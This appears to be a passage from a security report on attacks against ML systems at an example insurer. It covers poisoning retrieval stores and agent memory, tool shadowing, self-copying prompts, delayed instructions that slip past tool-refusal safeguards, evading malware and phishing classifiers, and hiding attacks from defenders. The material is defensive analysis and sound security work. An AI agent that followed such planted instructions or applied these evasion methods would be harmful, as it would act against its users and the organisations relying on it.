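The high rates depend on some assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker knew the exact wording of each question, but a claims handler will use her own words. When Zou and colleagues had another model reword the questions, success fell only to 87%, 93% and 79%. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps (72%, 58% and 52%). The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may handle conflicting passages differently.

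Five planted passages also leave little room for correct ones when the system retrieves only five. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted ones than ones containing the correct answer. If the insurer's procedure for storm claims appears in several genuine documents, the attacker probably has to plant more passages. But the same paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack it presents as more practical, so having several genuine copies helps but doesn't guarantee protection.

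Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that legitimate documents are included. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on the 5.2-million-passage store, perhaps because few of the other 45 passages contained the correct answer. If the insurer retrieved 50 passages of 300 words instead of ten, it would give the model 15,000 words with every question, which would cost more and slow the answer.

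Spot checks on unrelated questions would not have exposed the attack. In a test with 1,000 other questions, planted passages were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### Six places for a foothold

An attacker can leave text in several places around the model, and each has its own writers and its own lifetime.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long the change lasts | What ends it |
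|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose text the indexing program reads | Until the passage leaves the index | Deleting the source and its indexed passages |
| Saved memory | The user, and the assistant itself; in a shared memory, every user | Across conversations | Deleting the entry, or expiry |
| Long conversation | Its participants, documents read during it, and anyone with a stolen key | As long as the model still receives the text | A new conversation, if nothing has reached memory |
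| Agent settings | Administrators, and any program allowed to change the file | Across restarts, in every agent that shares the settings | Restoring the approved settings and reloading the agents |
| Tool definition | The tool's publisher, and anyone who takes over its code or server | As long as the agent loads that version | Disconnecting the tool or returning to an approved version |
| Self-copying prompt | Whoever plants the first copy, then the models that repeat it | As long as one copy remains where a model reads it | Removing every copy |

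Deleting from a retrieval store can be harder than it appears from the first row. MITRE describes False RAG Entry Injection, an attack in which part of an ordinary document looks to the model like a separate retrieved document, perhaps with its own title, author and date. The store has no record of this second document, so monitoring tools miss it, and defenders can't delete it by name but have to find the document that contains it.

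### Saved memory

The model treats the notes in an assistant's memory as the user's wishes. An attacker who gets one sentence into the memory can influence conversations unrelated to the document or link that put it there. The note is stored in the supplier's database, so replacing the laptop or changing the password doesn't remove it.

Companies already try to plant instructions in assistants' memory for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a button that offers to summarize the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft checked AI-related links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All came from real businesses, including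 a security vendor. Free software makes such buttons easy to add.

These were attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time. In a demonstration with an invented website, one click was enough to put the site on an assistant's list of trusted sources. But Microsoft reports that several behaviors described earlier no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant, after it added protections. Microsoft sells both Copilot and the security software that finds the links, so an independent test across products would be more informative. MITRE rates memory poisoning as "demonstrated" but not yet "realized", which fits this evidence.

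Microsoft compares the practice with adware, unwanted software that keeps showing advertisements on a computer. Adware has to install a program or a browser extension, which antivirus software can find and remove, whereas a note saying that a certain supplier is reliable is one sentence in a database. An employee who reads it may well think she asked for it herself.

### A memory shared by all users

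Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents whose users all share one such memory. The attacker needs no access to the database. He questions the agent as any user would, but adds a false explanation, for example that one patient's data now belongs under another patient's number. The agent follows this explanation in its reasoning and saves the exchange. Over several rounds the attacker shortens the explanation, until the saved question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still contains the switch. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and may copy their reasoning.

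The researchers tested agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o that handled hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the injections worked, and the agent then reasoned as the attacker wanted for 76.8% of the victim's questions. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

The memories in these tests were tiny. They started with four records or none, and in the hospital and shopping tests the attacker asked 15 of the 65 questions, almost a quarter. Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest questions from 25 to 100. Success on one hospital dataset dropped from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on the other hospital dataset and in the shopping test. These tests don't show how well the attack would work against a memory with 100,000 records. As with retrieval stores, its success probably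 depends on how many honest records resemble the victim's question.

Asking users for feedback gives little protection, because an attacker can approve their own tasks. The shopping agent saved only tasks it had carried out correctly, but the user could judge whether it had.

A second model that screens questions before they reach the agent did little better. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 123 of 135 attack questions on one hospital dataset, but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate ones. On the shopping agent, it flagged no legitimate questions but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. With an instruction written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 on the hospital dataset and none on the shopping agent.

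### Long conversations

An assistant usually sends earlier messages to the model again with each new one, so an instruction in the third message can still affect the answer to the thirtieth. MITRE points out that models can now read much longer texts, so such an instruction can last longer. When an agent works in a group chat, the instruction can affect several people, because the model reads one participant's message when the agent replies to the others.

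Starting a new conversation ends the effect of a malicious instruction, though the user has to explain the task again. This doesn't work if the assistant has already saved the instruction to memory. Some products also replace old messages with a summary, which may keep the instruction in other words.

Some agents refuse to use certain tools while handling untrusted text. MITRE describes attackers who get around this useful safeguard by making their instruction conditional on a later event, such as the user's next request, when the refusal no longer applies. To prevent this, the refusal would have to last for the rest of the conversation. An assistant that had read one customer's email could then open no more tickets until the employee started a new conversation, which would often interrupt claims handlers, who read customers' emails all day.

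### Agent settings

A changed agent setting is the most like a startup entry of these footholds, because the agent loads its settings each time it starts, often from a file at a known location. The attacker can change the system prompt, point the agent to a different source of documents or turn off human confirmation of actions. MITRE notes that such a change outlasts any single agent and affects all agents that share the file.

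An attacker usually needs more access to change an agent's settings file than to send an email. The attacker must take over an administrator's account or a program with permission to write to the file. In some products the agent itself has this permission, so a planted document could lead it to weaken its own settings, and the change would remain after somebody deleted the document.

Defenders have better tools for detecting changes to settings. File monitoring can report the change, and comparing hashes will show any difference from the approved version. If a supplier keeps the settings on its own servers, the insurer depends on the supplier's log instead.

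### Tool definitions

A malicious tool definition can contain instructions for the model to collect extra data or hide an action from the user. These instructions can work even if the agent never uses the malicious tool, because the definitions of all connected tools may reach the model together, and the text of one can change how the model uses another. MITRE calls this tool shadowing. A person who approves a tool may see only part of its definition, because some products show users less of it than they send to the model.

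In July 2026 MITRE divided tool poisoning into three kinds. It rates changes to a tool's definition "demonstrated". It rates changes to a tool's code "realized", citing a report of an email tool that stole its users' mail. Changed code does not need to influence the model, since an email tool can send the requested message and secretly add another recipient. MITRE rates the third kind, in which the tool returns text meant to steer the model, only "feasible".

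Approving a tool once is not enough, because its publisher can release a clean version, wait for companies to adopt it and add the malicious part in an update. Removing the tool from a public catalogue doesn't help those who have already installed it. The insurer can pin the version it uses, but then it has to review and install each security update itself. Pinning also offers less protection when a tool runs on the publisher's server, where the code can change while the tool's definition stays the same.

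An uncompromised tool can also return text that an attacker has planted in a data source it reads. MITRE classifies this separately. Replacing the tool would not fix the problem, because the text would still be in the source.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An attacker can write a prompt that makes a model repeat the prompt in its output, and another model that reads that output may repeat it again. At the insurer, the assistant might copy such a prompt from a customer's email into a support ticket, which the indexing program might later add to the retrieval store. The ticket would remain even if someone deleted the email.

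Whether the copies spread depends on how many new ones each copy produces. Let n be the number of relevant questions asked before somebody removes a copy, p the probability that the model repeats the prompt for each of them, and s the share of those outputs that another model can later retrieve. Each copy then produces on average

R = n × p × s

new ones. With ten questions, a probability of 0.15 and a share of 0.2, R is 0.3. The copies die out, and the expected total including the first is 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. If every output goes back into the store, s is 1 and R is 1.5, so the number of copies grows.

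All these values are invented, but they suggest that leaving the assistant's own output out of the index would be an easy defense. However, staff could then no longer use the assistant to find solutions in tickets it has written. MITRE rates self-copying prompts as "demonstrated".

### What the defenses cost in usefulness

Source permissions determine whose text can enter the store. If the insurer kept claims mail out of the general index, the email of 2 March would not be retrieved when the claims handler asks about procedure. But handlers also ask about particular customers, and those answers are in the mail. The insurer could put the mail in a second index, searched only for questions about a named claim, which would answer those questions and still keep the mail out of answers about procedure. Handlers would then have to choose which index to search, and a planted email could still affect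 answers about its own claim. An attacker could also still plant text in employees' shared folders, unless the insurer limits the index to reviewed documents, which are often out of date.

Provenance labels show the model and the employee where each passage came from. They make the assistant only slightly less useful, because it can still search everything, though longer answers with more labels are more tiring to read. The indexing program has to attach the labels outside the text, since an attacker can write a false author and date inside it. A label such as "email from an outside sender" gives the claims handler a good reason to doubt a new procedure. Labels don't force the model to ignore an instruction, so they work best when other software also acts on them, for instance by refusing a tool call that results from outside mail.

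Expiry limits how long a planted text can do harm. If a relevant question comes up every nine days and each has the 15% chance from the earlier example, a passage that stays for 90 days changes 1.5 outputs on average, and one that stays for 30 days changes 0.5. Many claims take longer than 30 days to settle, so a 30-day limit would remove mail that handlers still need. Expiry suits saved memory better, because employees would only have to repeat their preferences from time to time. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry does little against an attacker who can write at will, because he can plant a record just before the victim asks.

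Users can find and delete bad notes if the assistant shows them what it has saved. Microsoft recommends reviewing these notes and clearing them from time to time, and Copilot also lets users turn memory off. If 1,000 employees each spent three minutes a month on this, it would take 50 hours a month, and many would skip it. A message when the assistant saves something is probably better, because the employee still remembers what she asked for. Neither measure suits a memory shared by all users, because no single employee can judge what belongs in it. Giving each user a separate memory would stop users from writing to each other's unless they took over an account, but the agent could then no longer learn from colleagues' work.

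Requiring approval for changes to settings and tools takes little staff time because such changes are rare. If the insurer makes ten a month and a second administrator spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take two and a half hours in total, though urgent fixes may have to wait for that person. The reviewer should read the full definition that the model receives, and the agent's account should not have permission to change the agent's settings. The insurer has too many saved memories and indexed emails to require approval for each one.

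Narrow tool permissions limit the damage if the other measures fail. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, reports that the agencies advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would exclude much of the work companies buy them to do.

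The insurer could let its assistant draft tickets and have employees submit them. Submitting 200 tickets a day at ten seconds each would take about 33 minutes of staff time. Some employees will soon submit drafts without reading them, so the form should show which passages led to the ticket. The assistant could still describe the false procedure to the claims handler, who may then carry it out herself with her own permissions.

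## Evading models that serve as security controls

In model evasion, an attacker changes only the input he sends to the classifier, whereas poisoning a training set or planting a document changes something inside the company. Evasion matters most when the classifier is a security control, such as a filter for malware, phishing, fraud or network intrusions.

### The score, the threshold and the attacker's problem

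Like the payment classifier, a malware or phishing filter blocks an object z, such as a file or an email, if the score f of its features φ(z) reaches the threshold t. The attacker needs a change T for which

f(φ(T(z))) < t,

and the changed object T(z) must still do its job. Malware has to run, and a phishing message has to persuade its reader. A fraudulent payment has to reach an account that the attacker controls, and an attack over the network has to reach its target machine. Without this second condition the problem would be trivial, since a phishing message with no link and no request will pass almost any filter.

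Suppose the insurer's phishing classifier is a logistic regression that blocks messages at 0.8 and scores one message at 0.97. The model computes a weighted sum of the message's features and converts it to a probability. The threshold corresponds to a sum of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and the message's score to ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.48, so the attacker must lower the sum by about 2.09. If each harmless feature he adds has a weight of −0.4, he needs six. If the insurer trains the model so that no weight is below −0.1, he needs at least 21.

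The insurer could instead lower the threshold to 0.5, which corresponds to a sum of 0. The attacker would then need nine features with a weight of −0.4. But the filter would also block every legitimate message that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. If these make up 0.5% of the 200,000 daily messages, the filter would raise 1,000 more false alarms a day.

### Why real objects are harder to change than numbers

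An image classifier can use pixels as its features. An attacker can set each pixel to any permitted value, so any set of feature values that fools the model is also an image the attacker can produce. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why software is different. A malware classifier's features may include the functions a program calls and the permissions it requests. Calculating which features to change is fairly easy, but the attacker then has to build a working program with exactly the resulting features, and such a program may not exist.

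Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on the attacker's changes to an object. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, and the object must still work and look genuine to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) applies such clean-up to email, with a detector that corrects spelling and separates joined words before it classifies a message.

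A change can also add features that the attacker didn't want. A new function call, for example, needs parameters and supporting code, which have features of their own. If x is the original row, δ the intended change and η these side effects, the model scores x + δ + η. In the earlier example, if adding a harmless feature with weight −0.4 also adds a suspicious one with weight +0.3, the sum falls by only 0.1, so the attacker needs 21 changes instead of six.

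Fraudsters and network intruders also face constraints when they try to evade detection models. A fraudster can split one large transfer into several small ones, but each payment gives the bank another chance to notice the fraud. An intruder can slow a network scan until its rate looks ordinary, but the scan may then take days.

Malware is in one respect easier to alter than an image such as a bank logo in an email, which still has to look right after the attacker changes it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so the attacker can add as many as he likes.

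Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Android malware classifiers despite these constraints. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and trained DREBIN, a well-known classifier, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly. With full knowledge of both models, they copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where it never ran, and used an emulator to check that the altered apps installed and started. Every altered app they built evaded its target classifier, although this figure excludes apps on which their tool crashed. Most alterations took less than 100 seconds.

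Attackers had to add more features to evade the hardened classifier than the ordinary one, but the finished apps differed little in size and complexity. Counting changed features therefore exaggerated the protection from hardening. The hardened classifier also missed more unaltered malware, detecting 4,108 of 5,952 malicious apps, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary version.

### Full knowledge, queries and substitute models

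Pierazzi and colleagues assumed their attacker had full knowledge because a defense shouldn't depend on secrecy. The assumption may also be realistic, since antivirus vendors install some of their models on customers' machines. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that an attacker could extract one. The attacker could then calculate which changes lower the score most and test them without contacting the company, but might still have to guess the threshold.

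An attacker who can only query the model learns much less from labels than from scores. If the threshold is 0.8, a change that lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.85 leaves the label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell that the change helped. A mail filter may not even return a label, because it can discard a message without telling the sender.

An attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model. According to MITRE, the attacker may train one on similar data, copy the target by recording its outputs, or use a ready-made model. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that an object that fools the substitute also fools the target. Attacks often transfer because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features. But a target that uses different features may be unaffected by the attacker's changes to the object, and one with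 a slightly different decision boundary may block an object that barely passed the substitute.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured these limits with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They tested all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target across seven types of classifier, three sets of features and two training years. In one test, they altered each malicious app until it passed the substitute, then sent it to the target. In the other, they trained a program on the substitute to choose which changes to make and when to submit the app. The program then had 20 queries per app against the target, which returned only labels, and could make further changes each time the target flagged the app.

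| Difference between substitute and target | Success of the finished app | Success of the learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples from the same year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Set of features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All of these | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Average over all pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% |

A different training year made no difference, so withholding the latest training data would have done little to protect the target. The type of classifier mattered more. When everything differed, only 4.2% of the finished apps got past the hardest target, but the learned strategy still succeeded 41.1% of the time.

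The attack's average success rate was 78.8%, but McFadden and colleagues still succeeded 59.4% of the time when they chose the same kinds of changes at random. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from having a good set of changes and 20 tries. Without rebuilding and running every app, the researchers calculated how each piece of added code would alter the features, so unforeseen side effects could make the real success rates lower.

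### Repeated attempts and past accuracy

Even a strong detector can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each variant of a file has a 2% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n variants passes is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

For 50 variants this is 64%, and for 114 it is about 90%.

Real attempts are correlated, because variants of one file share most of their features and are checked by the same model. Suppose that for one malicious file in ten, each variant has a 20% chance of passing the detector, and that variants of the other nine never pass. The average chance is still 2%, but an attacker who picks a file at random and sends 50 variants now has only about a 10% chance of getting any through. If he picks a file whose variants can pass, about ten of the 50 will.

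Attempts also depend on each other because both sides learn. An attacker who sees which variants fail can choose better ones, which raises the chance that each later attempt succeeds. The defender may block the sender or notice a run of similar queries, which lowers that chance. The 64% figure shows why a small failure rate isn't reassuring, but a risk assessment shouldn't use it as a forecast.

The detection rate in an ordinary product test has a related weakness. It is an average over past malware, most of which nobody wrote with this detector in mind. An adapting attacker takes one program and searches for the version with the lowest score. To measure resistance to him, a tester needs the share of malicious programs for which

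min f(φ(T(z))) ≥ t,

where the minimum covers every change T that the attacker could make. Nobody can try every change, so Ponte and colleagues run several attacks on each program and count it as missed if any of them works. The result may still flatter the detector, because someone may find a better attack.

A detector can improve on ordinary apps and still be easy to evade. In one of McFadden and colleagues' tests, detectors received 400 newly labeled apps every month. Over three years, this raised their average performance on ordinary apps from 26.7 to 49.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. An attacker who had trained with full access to the original detector still succeeded 98.2% of the time.

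### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In the best-known commercial case, from July 2019, researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the antivirus product of Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. They found that the product's machine learning model, which it relied on heavily, gave too much weight to features typical of a particular video game. Adding text from the game to malware could therefore make the model score it as safe, without making the malware less harmful.

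Cylance responded with an update that added checks for manipulated input, removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, and changed the model to detect when a few features had a disproportionate effect on the score. Ponte and colleagues cite the public warning about the flaw as evidence that partial knowledge of a commercial detector can be enough to evade it.

The case is old and can't be used to judge the products on sale today. But any model that adds up evidence for and against a file can make the same kind of mistake, because harmless text can offset the signs of malice without making the code any safer.

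### Recent tests of malware and phishing detectors

Ponte and colleagues built a Windows malware detector with three layers, modeled on what commercial vendors disclose about theirs. The first layer checks files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. A static model then examines the file without running it, and a behavior model examines what the program does in an emulator. The researchers tested the system on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 harmless files, with the false-alarm rate set at about 1%.

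They then altered 700 of the malicious files with two published methods that add content without affecting how the program runs. Each attack could make up to 500 queries to a substitute model or a copy of the static model. In the standard version of the detector, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. Vendors often store signatures on the customer's machine, so 25% is the safer figure for planning. The researchers didn't adjust their attacks against the complete system because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long, so an attacker with more time might do better.

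Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a different Windows detector over five monthly updates. An attacker who knew the model fully and could change its input features directly succeeded every time. An attacker who had to alter working programs and saw only the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. Some of this gap probably comes from having to alter working programs, but the second attacker also knew less about the model, so the test can't show how much.

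Language models can also serve as phishing detectors. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models, all since superseded, on messages in four languages. The models caught between 88.9% and 100% of the phishing messages, but their false-alarm rates varied far more.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
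| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of nine phishing messages and 170 legitimate ones in each language. A single phishing message changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points, so 88.9% and 100% are hard to tell apart. The false-alarm rates are based on more messages and are too high for a mail filter that blocks messages automatically. Even at 2.4%, the insurer would block about 4,800 legitimate messages a day. The study also found these detectors vulnerable to prompt injection, which does not affect conventional classifiers.

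Rewording alone can change how well a detector recognizes phishing. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, tested detectors on three rewritten versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages and found significant differences in how well they were recognized. Detectors that were robust to messages from one language model were not necessarily robust to those from another, so a company that tests its filter with only one model may get a result that applies only to that model.

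### What the defenses cost

If making a malware detector more robust also makes it less accurate, a company can accept either more false alarms or more missed attacks. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the less accurate model misses more malware, and lowering the detection threshold to catch that malware blocks more harmless files. A study that reports no increase in false alarms may have fixed their rate in advance, so readers should also check whether the model detects less ordinary malware.

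**Adversarial training** means adding correctly labeled evasive examples to the training data and retraining, usually over several rounds. After 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues had reduced the success rate of their own attack to 9.9% and of another attack to 16.3%, even though both attackers had full knowledge of the model. The detectors' F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed malware, dropped from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use.

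This protection extended little beyond the changes used in training. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors against half of the changes available to the attack. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with that half and 91.3% with the full set. Li and colleagues found that training against altered features did not protect their detector from altered programs, or vice versa. Their strongest defense against altered programs cut the attack's success rate from 13% to 3.2%, but detection of ordinary malware fell by 32 to 44%. A simpler version cut the success rate to 5.1% and detected about as much ordinary malware as before.

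An attack's success rate may be very low because the attacker did not adapt to the defense. McFadden and colleagues combined adversarial training with monthly updates and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.6%, with almost no loss in ordinary detection compared with monthly updates alone. But the attacker in that test kept using a strategy learned against the original detector. Against adversarial training without the updates, such a fixed strategy succeeded only 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who trained against the hardened detector succeeded 9.9% of the time, as mentioned above.

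**Constrained features** come closer to a guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues consider features that the attacker's changes can only raise, in a model whose score never falls when a feature rises. For any file that the detector blocks,

f(φ(T(z))) ≥ f(φ(z)) ≥ t,

so it stays blocked whatever the attacker adds. Such a model can't make Cylance's mistake, because nothing added to a file counts in its favor.

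Few features qualify. The number of suspicious strings in a file does, but their proportion doesn't, because an attacker can lower it by adding harmless strings. If 5 of a file's 100 strings are suspicious, adding 900 harmless ones lowers the proportion from 5% to 0.5%. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features, compared with several thousand in a common set. They note that an earlier detector of this type lost a lot of accuracy, which means it would have to miss more malware or block more legitimate software that looks unusual. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code.

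Another proposal is a model that learns from examples of attacks how to combine features. For instance, if an attacker can swap one function for an equivalent one, the model can use the total number of calls to both, which the swap leaves unchanged. This lets the model use more features, but it protects only against the kinds of change in the examples.

Adding layers to a detector increases processing time. The most robust version of Ponte and colleagues' detector ran every file in the emulator unless an earlier layer had judged it malicious or recognized it as a known safe file. It took at least four seconds per file on average, so 20,000 attachments a day would require at least 22 hours of processing.

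Other versions were about ten times faster because they skipped the emulator whenever the static model was confident. The version that was quickest to train detected about 96% of ordinary malware at 1% false alarms, so it would have done well in a product test. But it was much easier to evade, because a file with a low enough score from the static model never reached the behavior model. The behavior model had trained on so few examples that it stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it. Better behavior models can also be evaded. *Tarallo* (2025) reports attack success rates of up to 99% with real programs against two such detectors.

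**Human review** is harder to judge, and Ponte and colleagues left it out of their tests. Its main advantage is that reviewers can use information the attacker doesn't control, for instance by phoning a customer about a payment. As with query detectors, the workload depends on the false alarm rate. At 1%, 20,000 harmless attachments a day would give reviewers 200 to check.

Reviewers usually see only the messages that the classifier flags, which don't include successful evasions. If they also read 200 of the insurer's 200,000 daily messages at random, they have a 0.1% chance of seeing any particular message. They would do better to read messages that scored just below the threshold, because an attacker who stops as soon as a variant passes will often end up there, although this will miss an attacker who keeps lowering the score.

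A company that buys its detectors can't retrain them or choose their features, so the defenses it controls are layering and review. It can also ask the vendor for the detection rate against an attacker who adapts to the product, and the false-alarm rate from the same test.

### A detector that keeps running

An intruder who controls a laptop may try to switch off its security program instead of evading the model inside it. This usually requires administrator rights. The disabled program no longer checks files, but it also stops reporting to the company's central server, and the defender can set an alarm for when those reports stop.

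A malware detector that has been evaded keeps running and reporting on schedule. Its log lists the malicious file as harmless, like thousands of others, and a check that the software is installed, up to date and active will find nothing wrong. The attacker gains less than by disabling the detector, however, because the detector still checks every other file. Endpoint or network monitoring may also detect what the malware does once it runs.

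The defender therefore often learns of the evasion from other evidence, perhaps days later, and then needs more than a log entry that reads "harmless". If the company records each file's score and hash, along with the model version, analysts can find which other machines received the same file. Altered variants have different hashes, so the company can find them only if it stores copies of files for a while and runs them through an updated detector.

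## Hiding an attack on the ML subsystem from its defenders

An attacker who targets the ML subsystem itself has to hide from the administrators, analysts and monitoring tools that watch it. He may not need to fool a classifier, as he would to get malware past an ML filter, because the company's own programs carry out much of the attack with permissions the company gave them.

### What a defender can miss

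The table groups the main techniques that MITRE lists for this purpose in ATLAS by what the defender fails to see.

| What the defender fails to see | ATLAS technique | Maturity | Linked ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful artifact that looks legitimate | Masquerading | Realized | Yes |
| | Corrupt AI Model | Realized | None |
| | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | Demonstrated | None |
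| An instruction hidden from a reader or filter | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated | None |
| | False RAG Entry Injection | Demonstrated | None |
| An action that comes after the inspection | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Demonstrated | None |
| A false citation | Citations | Demonstrated | None |
| A trusted component that later changes | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Realized | None |

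Release 2026.07 predates the AI techniques that ATT&CK added in October, so later releases may fill some of the gaps in the last column.

Masquerading means changing an artifact's name, location or metadata to make it look legitimate. On a public model registry, an attacker can also take over the name of a trusted publisher who has deleted or renamed their account. A pipeline that requests the model only by name will then download the attacker's file. Checking the file against the hash of the approved version would stop this.

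In Corrupt AI Model, the attacker damages a model file so that a scanner can't read it properly, though code inside may still run before loading fails. An administrator sees a scan error and a model that won't load, and may assume the download was faulty. The insurer should treat the scan error as an alarm and keep the file for an analyst. Reputation inflation is harder to counter because the attacker first collects real downloads and publishes useful projects, so checking that the downloads are genuine doesn't help.

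Hidden instructions work because a person, a filter and a model can each receive a different version of the same document. The person sees the displayed page, while the model receives text extracted from the file, which may include parts the display leaves out. The filter should therefore examine exactly the text the model will receive, and analysts should be able to compare that text with the displayed page.

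A filter that checks each message separately can miss an instruction planted in a document for the model to follow later. It finds nothing to block when the document arrives, and when the model acts on the instruction, the latest message is an ordinary request.

MITRE describes three kinds of false citation. The assistant may cite the wrong document, invent one, or correctly cite a document that the attacker supplied. Software can catch many of the first two kinds by checking that the document exists and contains the quoted passage, but the third kind passes that check. For example, if the assistant cites the planted storm-claim email, the link opens a real message in the claims mailbox, and the claims handler has to decide whether a stranger's email is a good source for company procedure.

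A rug pull, the kind of malicious update described earlier for agent tools, can also affect models. MITRE classifies it as defense evasion because reviewers often examine a component most closely when they first choose it.

### One ticket in seven logs

The planted email of 2 March shows how an attack can consist entirely of authorized events. When the claims handler's question on 20 April leads the assistant to open a support ticket, the search server confirms that the service account may read the documents, and the ticket system confirms that the account may open tickets. Both checks are correct, but neither system receives any information about why the assistant opened the ticket.

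Suppose the insurer has improved its logs since the first inventory. They would contain these records:

| Log | What it contains | What links it to other logs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The handler's browser connects to the assistant; no unfamiliar program starts | Machine and time |
| Identity | The handler and the service account log in from their usual machines | Account and session number |
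| Application: search | The service account reads ten permitted documents | Request number, passage identifiers |
| Application: tickets | The service account opens a ticket | Request number |
| Model | Model version, question, ten passages, one tool call | Request number, passage identifiers |
| Application: index | One passage came from a message in the claims mailbox on 2 March | Passage identifier, message number |
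| Application: mail | The message came from an outside sender | Message number |

An analyst can follow the chain backwards:

ticket → request → passages → message → sender.

The endpoint and identity logs contain no evidence of a stolen account or a malicious program, so an investigation limited to them would find nothing wrong. Using the logs in the first inventory, investigators could trace the attack only as far as the passage, because the retrieval store recorded only the time of its last update. If the insurer kept mail logs for only 30 days, the entry for the email would also be gone, because the email arrived 49 days before the ticket. The record of a passage's source should last at least as long as the passage stays in the index.

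Matching records by time is a poor substitute for a shared request number. The clocks on two servers may differ by 30 seconds, and if employees ask 5,000 questions in an eight-hour day, about ten questions fall within 30 seconds of any moment.

Even the complete chain shows only that the email was in the model's input when the assistant opened the ticket. To test whether it was the cause, the analyst can disconnect the ticket tool and repeat the question ten times with the passage and ten times without it. Suppose the model requests a ticket in six of the runs with the passage and in none of the others. If the passage made no difference, the chance that all six requests would fall in the first group is

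C(10, 6) / C(20, 6) = 210 / 38,760 ≈ 0.5%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The test needs the same model version and the same text, so it may no longer be possible if the supplier has replaced the model.

### Tests of model-file scanners

Most scanners for model files are static. They read a file without loading it and search for functions that could run an attacker's code. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that instead loads the model in a separate process and records its calls to the operating system. The paper compares ModelShield with six other tools on 84 files labeled malicious and 252 harmless ones.

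| Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |
| DynaHug | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |

The comparison is independent for the first four tools, but PickleBall's developers published the test files, and Ali and Case built ModelShield. DynaHug missed nothing only because it flagged every file.

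Whether ModelShield's 37 misses count as misses depends partly on how "malicious" is defined. Twenty-three of the files ran without doing anything harmful, often just printing a message, and one contained no malicious code. Others were broken or needed software that the test machine lacked. A static scanner flags such files because they contain a suspicious function, but it also flags harmless models that use the same function. A runtime scanner avoids those false alarms but can detect only what a file does during the test. Malware can exploit this limitation by recognizing a test environment and changing its behavior there, a technique MITRE rates as "realized".

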